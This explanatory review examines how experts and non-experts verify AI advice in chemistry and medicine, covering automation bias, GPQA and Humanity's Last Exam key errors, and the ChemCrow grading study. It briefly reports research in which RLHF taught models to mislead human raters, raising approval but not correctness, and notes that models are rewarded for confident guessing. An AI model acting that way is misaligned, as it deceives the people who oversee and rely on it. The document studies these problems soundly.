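# How Well Experts and Non-Experts Can Verify AI Advice in Chemistry and Medicine

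## What checking AI advice involves

Verifying AI advice means deciding whether a recommendation is correct and safe for the specific case, without relying on how confident it sounds. Students and chemists ask AI systems for laboratory procedures, and patients and physicians ask them for diagnoses and treatment plans. About 66% of American physicians use such systems, according to *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025). The person checking the advice may be a domain expert, who has training and practice in the exact field of the question, or a non-specialist, meaning anyone else, including skilled people from other fields, such as a cardiologist checking advice about a skin rash.

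Most of this advice comes from language models, programs that learn the statistical patterns of a large body of text and then write new text that fits those patterns. Text can fit the patterns and still be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the correct format. Presumably the training text contained many birthdays but rarely or never Kalai's. They also calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns the text's patterns, should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

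Later training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Developers mostly grade models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student in a multiple-choice exam, scores higher by guessing. Developers also train models on human approval. In the experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), this training raised approval but barely raised correctness. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, cautions that findings on early models may overstate some failures of newer ones, which often search for documents before answering. Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also applies to models that search.

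A wrong answer can therefore be as clear and specific as a right one. Length isn't a reliable guide either. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have a formal measure of whether an explanation exposes errors, and word count is a poor substitute for it.

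### Five ways to check

The easiest check is to compare the advice with what the reader already knows. A chemist who reads that ethanol boils at 98 °C will object, knowing that it boils at 78 °C. A nurse who reads that antibiotics shorten a common cold will also object, knowing that viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. This check takes no equipment, but the reader's knowledge has to be specific enough to reveal the error. Someone who remembers only that ethanol boils at a lower temperature than water would not notice that 98 °C is wrong.

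Working the problem out independently takes a method, the input data and some time. For example, one litre of a 0.5 molar solution of table salt needs half a mole of salt, which at 58.4 grams per mole is 29.2 grams. A person who weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.75 metres tall has a body mass index of 70 / 1.75², or 22.9. Doing the calculation before reading the advice is safer, because a reader who has seen the answer may retrace the steps that led to it.

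To check AI advice against its sources, a person needs access to them and enough training to read them. A student can look up the melting point of aspirin in the handbook that an answer cites. A patient who reads that adults need a tetanus booster every ten years can open the vaccination schedule cited for the claim, and may find that it was written for another country. In the conceptual paper *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) divide this check into three questions: does the source exist, does it support the specific claim, and is it adequate for this user and this decision?

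An AI answer can cite a source that does not exist, is unreliable, or does not support the claim. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes models that cited nonexistent books and articles or attributed content to the wrong reference. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* found that 72.7% of the 3,081 links in Microsoft Copilot's answers about dietary supplements led to sources it classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated sites. Checking whether a real source supports a claim is slow. For *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers separately compared each source with the claims attributed to it, graded the support as full, partial or absent, then settled their disagreements. In *Using Large Language Models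 to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, models answered background questions for medical reviews within seconds, and people then spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the answers.

Few ordinary users open the references a chatbot gives. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every chatbot. Engagement was highest on ChatGPT, with rates of about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that sources beside an answer make it seem more credible, so links can reassure even people who never open them.

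Asking another person requires finding someone with the right training and giving them the details of the case. A student can show a laboratory technician a plan for growing salt crystals, and a hay-fever sufferer can ask a pharmacist whether a tablet causes drowsiness. Asking another model is easier, but its agreement is evidence only if it could have made different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors.

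Outside science, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an older model, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

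Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than models reviewing their own work, provided that a strong model did the final review. A second model may therefore catch errors, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that the advice is right than a user might suppose.

The remaining method is to try the advice and measure the result. A student can mix a buffer solution from the AI's recipe and check its pH with a calibrated meter. Someone who cuts down on salt to lower their blood pressure can take readings with a home monitor for several weeks. This method requires a working instrument and the skill to use it, and it suits only advice that can fail without hurting anyone.

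Checking advice by its outcome also requires that the outcome arrive soon and have one likely cause. The pH meter gives a reading within a minute. Blood pressure, however, varies from day to day for many reasons, and a cold goes away whether or not the remedy did anything. A low yield in a chemical preparation may come from a bad recipe or a student's poor technique. In such cases the user sees a result but still does not know whether the advice was right. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a piece of advice injures one user in a hundred, a person who follows it fifty times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the injury, and will probably trust the source more as a result. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift.

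### What the advice leaves out

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which a reader can compare with a textbook or check by following a link. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a search for cues, which succeeds only if the cues are accessible and the person can recognise them, and a missing recommendation leaves no cue in the text. Wu and colleagues give the simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection. Good advice may include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and an explanation of which symptoms should bring the patient back. An answer with only the test and the antibiotic contains no false sentence, but a patient who gets worse at home may not know to return. To notice the gap, a reader must already know what belongs in the answer, which is why working the problem out beforehand helps most with omissions.

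Omissions matter a good deal in medicine. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on cases built from physicians' written questions to specialists. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Strict scoring accounts for some of these omissions, since the model that graded the answers often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. *IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of six models, found a similar pattern. The models' average scores for harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while none averaged above 0.61 for harm from what it recommended.

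### Counting errors, catches and false alarms

To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. This may be a measured melting point in chemistry or a biopsy result in medicine. When no measurement can determine the answer, a panel of experts provides the standard. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible medical actions without seeing one another's ratings.

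Experts disagree, so studies also report inter-rater agreement, how often independent judges reach the same verdict. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 answers right and 10 wrong. Even if they picked at random they would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The statistic kappa removes this share:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

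If the two reviewers agree on 90 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. When physicians judged whether answers contained particular recommendations, Wu and colleagues measured an average of 0.784 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Judges with a high kappa can still be wrong, because people who learned from the same textbook can share its mistakes.

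With a reference standard in place, two rates describe a checker. The detection rate is the share of wrong advice that the checker rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct advice that the checker wrongly rejects. Take 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and three readers:

| Reader | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Judged correctly | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
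|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Selective | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 89 | 80% | 10% |
| Warier | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 81 | 90% | 20% |

The reader who accepts everything has the highest accuracy but catches no errors. The selective reader's accuracy is one percentage point lower, but this reader catches 80% of the errors. Of the 83 pieces of advice the selective reader follows, 2 (2.4%) are wrong, compared with 10% for the reader who accepts everything. The selective reader also rejects 9 pieces of good advice or sets them aside for a closer look. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless delay.

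The warier reader is no better than the selective reader at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory separates a checker's ability to do this (d′) from the checker's readiness to reject. It defines d′ as z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The selective reader's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and the warier reader's is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. The warier reader is only readier to reject, and this lowers accuracy from 89% to 81%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in language models checking restaurant recommendations. As the models received more detailed accounts of how a recommendation was produced, one of the five went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Together, the five caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. The models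 were always shown the evidence against each wrong recommendation, which made errors far easier to detect than they usually are in a clinic or laboratory.

### Automation bias

People sometimes follow a machine's output even when their own knowledge or other available evidence could have shown them it was wrong. Researchers call this automation bias and studied it long before language models existed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs in nine invented cases, each with one error in its list of drugs. The students could consult a standard drug reference throughout. The researchers warned them that the prescribing software's alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to double-check.

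With no alerts, the students missed 49.1% of the errors. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, the students missed 77.8% of the errors. They also withheld the safe drug 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% with no alerts. The increase in missed errors from 49.1% to 77.8% is automation bias; the original 49.1% reflects how hard the students found the task without alerts. These were students using simple alerts, but practising clinicians have made the same kind of mistake. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

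People who use chatbots must also decide whether to check the advice at all. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look at other sources. Those who knew more about chatbots checked no more often than others, but did better when the chatbot was wrong.

### Rating, using and detecting

Studies of AI advice measure three different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. In some, people rate the advice for quality, trust or satisfaction. People can rate inaccurate answers highly, and in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, chatbot users who seldom opened a reference were still mostly satisfied.

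Other studies measure use, meaning whether people reach better answers with the advice than without it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, and their confidence by far more than that gain justified. People can become more accurate this way without checking the advice. Someone who would get 70 of 100 questions right alone, but copies every answer from a model that gets 90 right, improves by 20 points without detecting any of the model's errors.

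To measure how well people detect wrong advice, researchers must show them both right and wrong advice and count how often they reject each. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did this with questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When participants saw an answer without an explanation or sources, they agreed with 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the incorrect ones. The researchers attribute the higher agreement with incorrect answers to their deliberately hard questions and do not expect it to hold in general.

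The same study can look encouraging or worrying depending on which of these it measured. In a trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they also left out many appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. These results describe how the physicians used the advice. A score for the finished plan doesn't show whether a physician considered a suggestion and rejected it or never read that far.

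## Chemistry test questions: experts, outsiders with web access, and faulty answer keys

Exam questions are easier to study than treatment plans because researchers can mark everyone against a key with one answer per question. In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of hard four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They tested the questions on specialists in each question's field and on skilled people from other fields who could search the web.

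### Specialists and outsiders on the same questions

The question writers held doctorates or were studying for them. Two other specialists in the writer's field answered each question, then read the writer's answer and explanation and commented on both. Three outsiders with similar training in a different field also tried to answer each question, using any website but no language model.

Everyone had a financial incentive to try hard. Writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong, and outsiders earned large bonuses for correct answers. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the full set of questions cost about $120,000. Outsiders spent more than 35 minutes per question on average.

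Specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly and outsiders 34%, according to LabIndex, an online index of AI benchmarks. These rates cover all 546 questions that Rein and colleagues collected, from which they later selected a main set of 448. The gap was wider in chemistry, where specialists answered about 72% correctly and outsiders about 31%.

Random guessing scores 25%, so the outsiders' 34% overstates how many answers they knew. If people either know an answer or guess at random among the four options, the share k that they know satisfies k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.34, so k is 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.53 for the specialists. By this estimate, the outsiders, who were skilled scientists with web access and more than half an hour per question, could work out about one answer in eight. The true share may be lower, because people can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

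### Why searching did not close the gap

An invented question, simpler than those in GPQA, shows where an outsider can go wrong. A chemist treats 1-methylcyclohexene with borane and then with alkaline hydrogen peroxide. 1-Methylcyclohexene is a ring of six carbon atoms with one double bond and a methyl group on one end of that bond. A carbon-13 NMR spectrum has one signal for each distinct kind of carbon atom. How many signals will the product's spectrum have?

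The two reagents add the parts of a water molecule across the double bond. Borane reverses the usual placement of the hydroxyl group, putting it on the carbon next to the one that carries the methyl group. The product has no symmetry, so its seven carbons give seven signals, which is the right answer. Someone who searches for how water adds to a double bond will soon find Markovnikov's rule, which puts the hydroxyl group on the same carbon as the methyl group. That molecule is symmetrical and would give only five signals.

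Every fact in this example is online, but the outsider struggles to know which rule applies. The wrong calculation gives five signals, which is plausible, so the outsider can't spot the mistake from the result. A GPQA question can require several such choices in a row, about a molecule that no web page discusses.

*GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* instead treats the questions as a test of retrieving information that search engines fail to bring up. This is partly right, since an outsider who happened to find a page on borane would get the example right. The 34% therefore applies to people using ordinary web search in 2023, and outsiders with better search tools might score higher. They would still need a way to know that the page they found was the relevant one.

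### Supervising a system that knows more

Rein and colleagues wanted questions that outsiders could not answer because they built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. A supervisor who cannot answer a question cannot simply mark the system's answer right or wrong, so researchers have proposed other methods, such as having two models argue for different answers while a person judges the argument.

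To test such a method, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer but someone else can. With GPQA, the outsiders can act as judges, and researchers can check their answers against the specialists' knowledge. The method helps outsiders tell right answers from wrong ones if it raises their score from 34% towards the specialists' score, not merely if they find the arguments convincing.

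In *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, Belshaw repeats the claim that the questions would remain useful for models much more capable than those available at the time. Rising model scores do not make the questions unsuitable for this research, because the experiment requires a model that knows more than the judge. Errors in the answer key do more damage, because a method that leads someone to the correct answer looks like a failure when the key is wrong.

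### How reliable is the key?

Specialists disagreed with the question writer's answer on 35% of GPQA questions. In a quarter of those cases, they explained their own mistake after seeing the writer's answer. Counting those cases as agreement raises the total from 65% to 74%. The other 26% includes both faulty questions and mistakes the specialists never recognised, so it is a rough upper limit on the share of faulty questions.

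Researchers mostly test models on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of 198 questions. For each question, either both specialists gave the answer in the key, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. This makes a faulty key less likely but does not rule it out.

The specialists' score on Diamond, which LabIndex gives as 81.3%, is also hard to interpret because their answers helped determine which questions were included. At least one of the two specialists answered each question correctly, so 81.3% means that the other was wrong on about 37% of the questions. A new specialist, whose answers had not affected the selection, might well score lower.

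Specialists can also accept a keyed answer without noticing that the question is flawed. One reviewer of a GPQA physics question admitted to a careless mistake and said they liked the question a lot. Another pointed out that it misused a technical term. The question also contained a wrong formula, but a physicist who read it after publication could still tell which option was correct.

### Humanity's Last Exam

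Faulty keys are a bigger problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers with graduate degrees examined a question only after several leading AI models had failed to answer it correctly. The reviewers did not have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

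Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to let faulty keys through, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had wrong keys and all of these passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. The later review would catch some of them, but its five-minute limit leaves little time to discover that a specialist's answer is wrong.

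In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered the 321 questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse checked the answers with its own literature-search agent, Crow, and with independent specialists. Peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with 29% of the answers (± 3.7 percentage points). About half had support in the literature, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

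One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, not a gas, that some chemists doubt it would behave as a noble element, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

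Another question was how long a sterile single-dose ampule remains usable after being punctured. The key's answer was one hour, citing an American pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the standard as allowing one hour only for vials, and concluded that an ampule's contents should be used immediately. They also found a slide presentation that could mislead a reader into giving the one-hour answer, and noted that AI research tools often repeat it.

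Some conflicts are less clear. According to the answer key for a question about snakeflies, biologists had recorded the adults feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this, but that does not prove that nobody ever saw it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the 29% as incorrect or misleading answers. This is a stronger claim than saying that they conflict with published papers, since papers can be wrong too. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its literature tool worked, although it brought in outside specialists. It released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

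### The reply from the benchmark's makers

Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They had already audited two samples of 300 questions, letting the question writers answer objections, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A further review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18%. That figure would rise to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range, if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question.

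So the two groups differ more over how many expert objections to uphold than over how often experts object. Phan and colleagues report that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed. If their panel was right each time, the one-dissenter rule would reject 7 of every 82 sound answers, a false alarm rate of about 9%. But the panel decided after the writers had argued for their own questions, and the writers may have talked some reviewers out of valid objections. In their defence, Phan and colleagues cite how often physicians disagree about complex health questions.

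Two of their other arguments are weaker. They say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. Such an answer may be right, but an outside checker cannot tell. They also say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but their instructions to reviewers required a precise question with "an objectively correct, univocal answer".

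The makers also paid the public to report errors, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and used the results to correct or remove items. They promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026, according to Scale AI's *From the Lab*.

Outside groups have continued to find problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. It also excluded questions with several defensible answers. One, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a competent engineer could be marked wrong.

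*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, approving 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. A revision could fix the answer, the question's wording or the worked solution, so the 1,143 revised questions did not necessarily all have wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher where the original question or answer had been wrong.

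At least part of the models' apparent failure therefore came from errors in the benchmark. How much is less certain, because Zhai and colleagues used models to help find the errors and suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the revised answer key may still favour the answers models tend to give.

### Answering is not the same as checking

The people in the GPQA study answered questions without seeing a suggested answer, whereas someone checking AI advice starts with an answer and usually an explanation. This can make the task easier, as it did for the GPQA specialists who recognised their own mistakes after seeing the question writer's answer. But a persuasive wrong explanation can make it harder. GPQA did not test this, since nobody gave the specialists deliberately wrong explanations.

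The FutureHouse audit was closer to real checking, because its reviewers started with an answer and a rationale and looked for evidence. But there was no better answer key to grade the reviewers against, so the audit shows how often they objected, not how often their objections were correct.

GPQA gives some idea of how well one method of checking would work. Suppose someone solves each question independently and rejects the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and spread evenly across the three wrong options. An outsider who is right 34% of the time would then reject 66% of the AI's correct answers and 78% of its wrong ones. They would accept the other 22% of wrong answers because they had chosen the same wrong option.

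An outsider would catch 78% of the errors but also reject 66% of the correct answers. That gives a d′ of only 0.36, so the outsider is mostly rejecting answers whether they are right or wrong. A specialist who is right 65% of the time would catch 88% of the errors and reject 35% of the correct answers, for a d′ of 1.58. These figures probably overstate how well both groups would do, because questions that an AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

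A faulty answer key can make even a perfect checker look bad. Suppose a chemist checks 100 AI answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones. If the key is wrong on a fifth of the questions, spread evenly, it counts 18 of the 90 right answers as errors. The 10 wrong answers still count as errors, provided none matches a mistake in the key. The chemist then appears to have caught only 10 of 28 errors, a detection rate of 36% instead of the true 100%. Simple accuracy falls much less, from 100% to 82%. Studies of error detection therefore need a more accurate key than studies that only compare models' overall scores.

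### Models now outscore the specialists

In June 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 93.5%, according to LabIndex. OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Some caution is warranted with a developer's own figures, although Epoch AI, a research organisation, has found such figures close to its own measurements. Google reported 86.4% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

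These scores are now so high that errors in the answer key matter again. LabIndex cites Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. A model that scores 96% misses only 8 questions. If the estimate is right, the model must match the key on at least half of the invalid questions, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers or was trained on those questions. A rise from 94% to 96% is therefore poor evidence that a model is better at chemistry.

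The change matters for specialists who check a model's answers by working out their own. A model that scores 94% gets about 186 of the 198 questions right and 12 wrong. A specialist who scores 81.3%, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would disagree with about 35 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones, so the model would be right in roughly three out of four disagreements. In 2023, when models scored far lower, a specialist could reasonably take a disagreement on one of these questions as a sign that the model was wrong. Now the specialist would do better to recheck both answers.

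Rechecking an answer means examining the reasoning behind it, which a GPQA Diamond score does not measure. When a model reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues advised their contributors to take steps such as adding more answer options. Such a model would get full marks on an exam, but someone in a laboratory may act on the faulty step. With the borane question, a chemist can read the model's explanation and see at once whether it put the hydroxyl group on the right carbon, while an outsider still has to find out which rule applies.

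## Chemists and AI models grading synthesis plans

A synthesis plan describes how to make a target molecule from substances a chemist can buy. Grading one is harder than grading an exam answer, because several routes can lead to the same molecule and no answer key lists them all. Researchers therefore ask chemists to grade the plans, or save time by asking another language model. In 2023 one team had chemists and a model grade the same answers, and they disagreed about which AI system was better.

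### The ChemCrow evaluation

The system being tested, ChemCrow, connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to chemistry software. GPT-4 writes down what information the task requires, calls a tool such as a literature search or a route planner, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. For comparison, the researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-4 without tools and told it to act as an expert chemist.

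In *ChemCrow*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) compared their system of the same name with GPT-4 alone on 12 tasks, scoring the answers themselves from 1 to 10. ChemCrow averaged 9.25 for correctness, against 4.79 for GPT-4, and 9.62 for completing the task, against 6.87. A separate copy of GPT-4, told to act as a teacher marking two students, rated the two systems about equally. Researchers who mark their own system may favour it, and the team recommended that impartial chemists repeat the comparison.

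The journal version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), partly addressed this. Four expert chemists graded answers to 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning. They scored each answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task, and said which of the two answers to each task they found more satisfying. To hide which system had written which answer, the researchers shuffled the order and had ChemCrow summarise its work in an ordinary chatbot style.

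The chemists rated ChemCrow higher than GPT-4 alone for correctness and completion, and about the same for reasoning, as expected since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. The GPT-4 grader preferred GPT-4 alone. The chemists rated GPT-4 alone higher on the insect repellent DEET and the painkiller paracetamol, two familiar molecules whose preparation it had probably memorised. ChemCrow had instructions to rely on its tools over its memory, which may have lowered its scores on these tasks.

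Part of the disagreement between the GPT-4 grader and the chemists comes from the marking instructions. The GPT-4 grader judged whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, while the chemists also gave a separate mark for the chemistry. A fairer comparison would have asked both the same questions. Still, a plan that produces the wrong molecule does not address the task, so a grader that detected the mistake should have marked it down.

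### A plan with a missing nitrogen

One of the 14 tasks was to make Takemoto's catalyst, a compound that speeds up certain reactions and favours one mirror-image form of their product. The catalyst has a ring of six carbon atoms, with a nitrogen attached to each of two neighbouring carbons. One nitrogen carries two methyl groups, and the other is part of a thiourea, a sulfur-containing group that links the ring to the rest of the molecule.

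ChemCrow proposed a single step that joins a diamine, which already has both nitrogens, to an isothiocyanate, which supplies the sulfur. An isothiocyanate forms a thiourea with a nitrogen that can lose a hydrogen atom. Only one of the diamine's nitrogens can, so the two molecules join in the right place.

GPT-4 alone proposed a six-stage plan, which the supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* prints in full. The starting material has the catalyst's nitrogen with two methyl groups, but an oxygen in place of the catalyst's other nitrogen. The plan adds a protecting group, a temporary cap that keeps part of a molecule from reacting, to this oxygen and removes it at the end. No stage replaces the oxygen with nitrogen, so the plan cannot produce the catalyst. Another stage is meant to make a "phenylamine" from the matching "aniline", but these are two names for the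 same compound.

The expert analysis found that the route did not lead to the product, used unnecessary protecting groups, and risked losing the required three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. The GPT-4 grader gave this plan the higher mark. It praised the attention to protecting groups and three-dimensional arrangement, and wrote that the answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". The grader seems to have given credit for terms that a good plan might contain, without checking what happened to the atoms at each step.

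The chemists had an advantage because the researchers had turned the chemical names in each answer into drawings. A missing nitrogen is much easier to see in a drawing than in a name such as 1-[3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl]-3-[2-(dimethylamino)cyclohexyl]thiourea. Some of GPT-4's names were so garbled that the researchers had to decide which molecules to draw, and this gave them some influence over what the panel saw. Despite the blinding, the panel may also have recognized ChemCrow's answers by their exact amounts and stirring times. The scores could therefore exaggerate the gap between the two systems, although the catalyst plan would still have been one nitrogen short if the researchers had read the names more generously.

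A model grader can also rank two plans correctly but miss the most important error. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 graded two plans for making the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, giving ChemCrow 9 out of 10 and GPT-4 alone 6. It took marks off the GPT-4 plan for missing reactant names and prices. Bran and colleagues found a more basic error in that plan, which called for a Friedel–Crafts acylation, a reaction that attaches a group to an aromatic ring, at a stage when the molecule had none.

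In an October 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues concluded that GPT-4, as a grader, could not tell "clearly wrong" answers from ChemCrow's. They dropped that sentence from the journal version's abstract but still wrote that model graders could not yet replace experts on tasks that need real-world knowledge. The study had only four chemists and 14 tasks, too few to give a useful error rate for the grader, but it includes clear examples of errors that chemists caught and the grader missed.

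### What a chemist checks

The usual way to make DEET joins an acid chloride, 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, to diethylamine. This one reaction is enough to show the main checks.

| Check | What the chemist looks for in a plan for DEET |
|---|---|
| Structure | The methyl group sits at position 3 of the ring. Moving it to position 4 gives a different compound with the same mass. |
| Site of reaction | The acid chloride should react with the nitrogen of diethylamine, but it also reacts with water, so the solvent must be dry. |
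| Order of steps | If the plan starts by making the acid chloride, any leftover chlorinating agent has to go before the amine is added, or it will use up the amine. |
| Quantities | The reaction releases hydrogen chloride, which ties up amine. The plan needs about two portions of amine for each portion of acid chloride, or another base. |
| Conditions | The reaction gives off heat, so the plan should specify a temperature and slow addition. |
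| Work-up | Washing with dilute acid removes spare amine and leaves the DEET behind in the organic solvent. |
| Hazards | The acid chloride is corrosive and releases hydrogen chloride in moist air, so the work belongs in a fume hood. |
| Precedent | A published preparation of DEET is better support than a paper on a loosely similar reaction. |

Longer routes need further checks. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, medicinal chemists judged complex routes partly on step efficiency, which covers the number of steps and whether the route builds separate pieces before joining them. The 2025 review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* adds the availability of starting materials and whether the route still works on a larger scale. A reaction that is acceptable on its own can also be a bad choice in a route, for example if it destroys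 a group that a later step needs.

The check on quantities is also useful for procedures that have worked. ChemCrow sent its DEET plan to a laboratory robot, which made the compound. The procedure in the ChemCrow supplement lists 4.1 millimoles of diethylamine, 3.2 millimoles of the acid chloride and no other base. If each molecule of DEET uses up two of amine, this much amine can make at most about 2.05 millimoles of DEET, or 64% of what the acid chloride would allow. The researchers identified the product by its mass but gave no yield, so the result shows that the plan made some DEET but doesn't establish that it was a good way to make it.

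The procedure for Takemoto's catalyst has a more obvious mistake. It lists 0.3 millilitres of a 1 molar solution as 3 millimoles, but that volume contains 0.3 millimoles. Someone preparing a larger batch would need to know which number is correct.

A careful non-specialist could catch that slip using only multiplication. The same is true of a flawed price comparison in *ChemCrow*, where the system had to work out whether making atorvastatin was cheaper than buying it. It compared the $91 total for whole packs of the ingredients with the $6 price of a single milligram of the drug, and recommended buying. But one of those packs held 250 milligrams of a compound one step away from atorvastatin, enough to make more than 200 milligrams of the drug if the reaction went well. Buying that amount would cost over $1,200.

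Finding the missing nitrogen, by contrast, requires someone who can read chemical structures. Even GPT-4 with tools had trouble reading them. When the researchers ran one task five times, the software predicted the right products each time, but in two runs GPT-4 described a molecule with an ethyl side chain as an alkene, a compound with a carbon–carbon double bond, and used the nonexistent double bond to explain the reaction.

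### Blind comparisons with published routes

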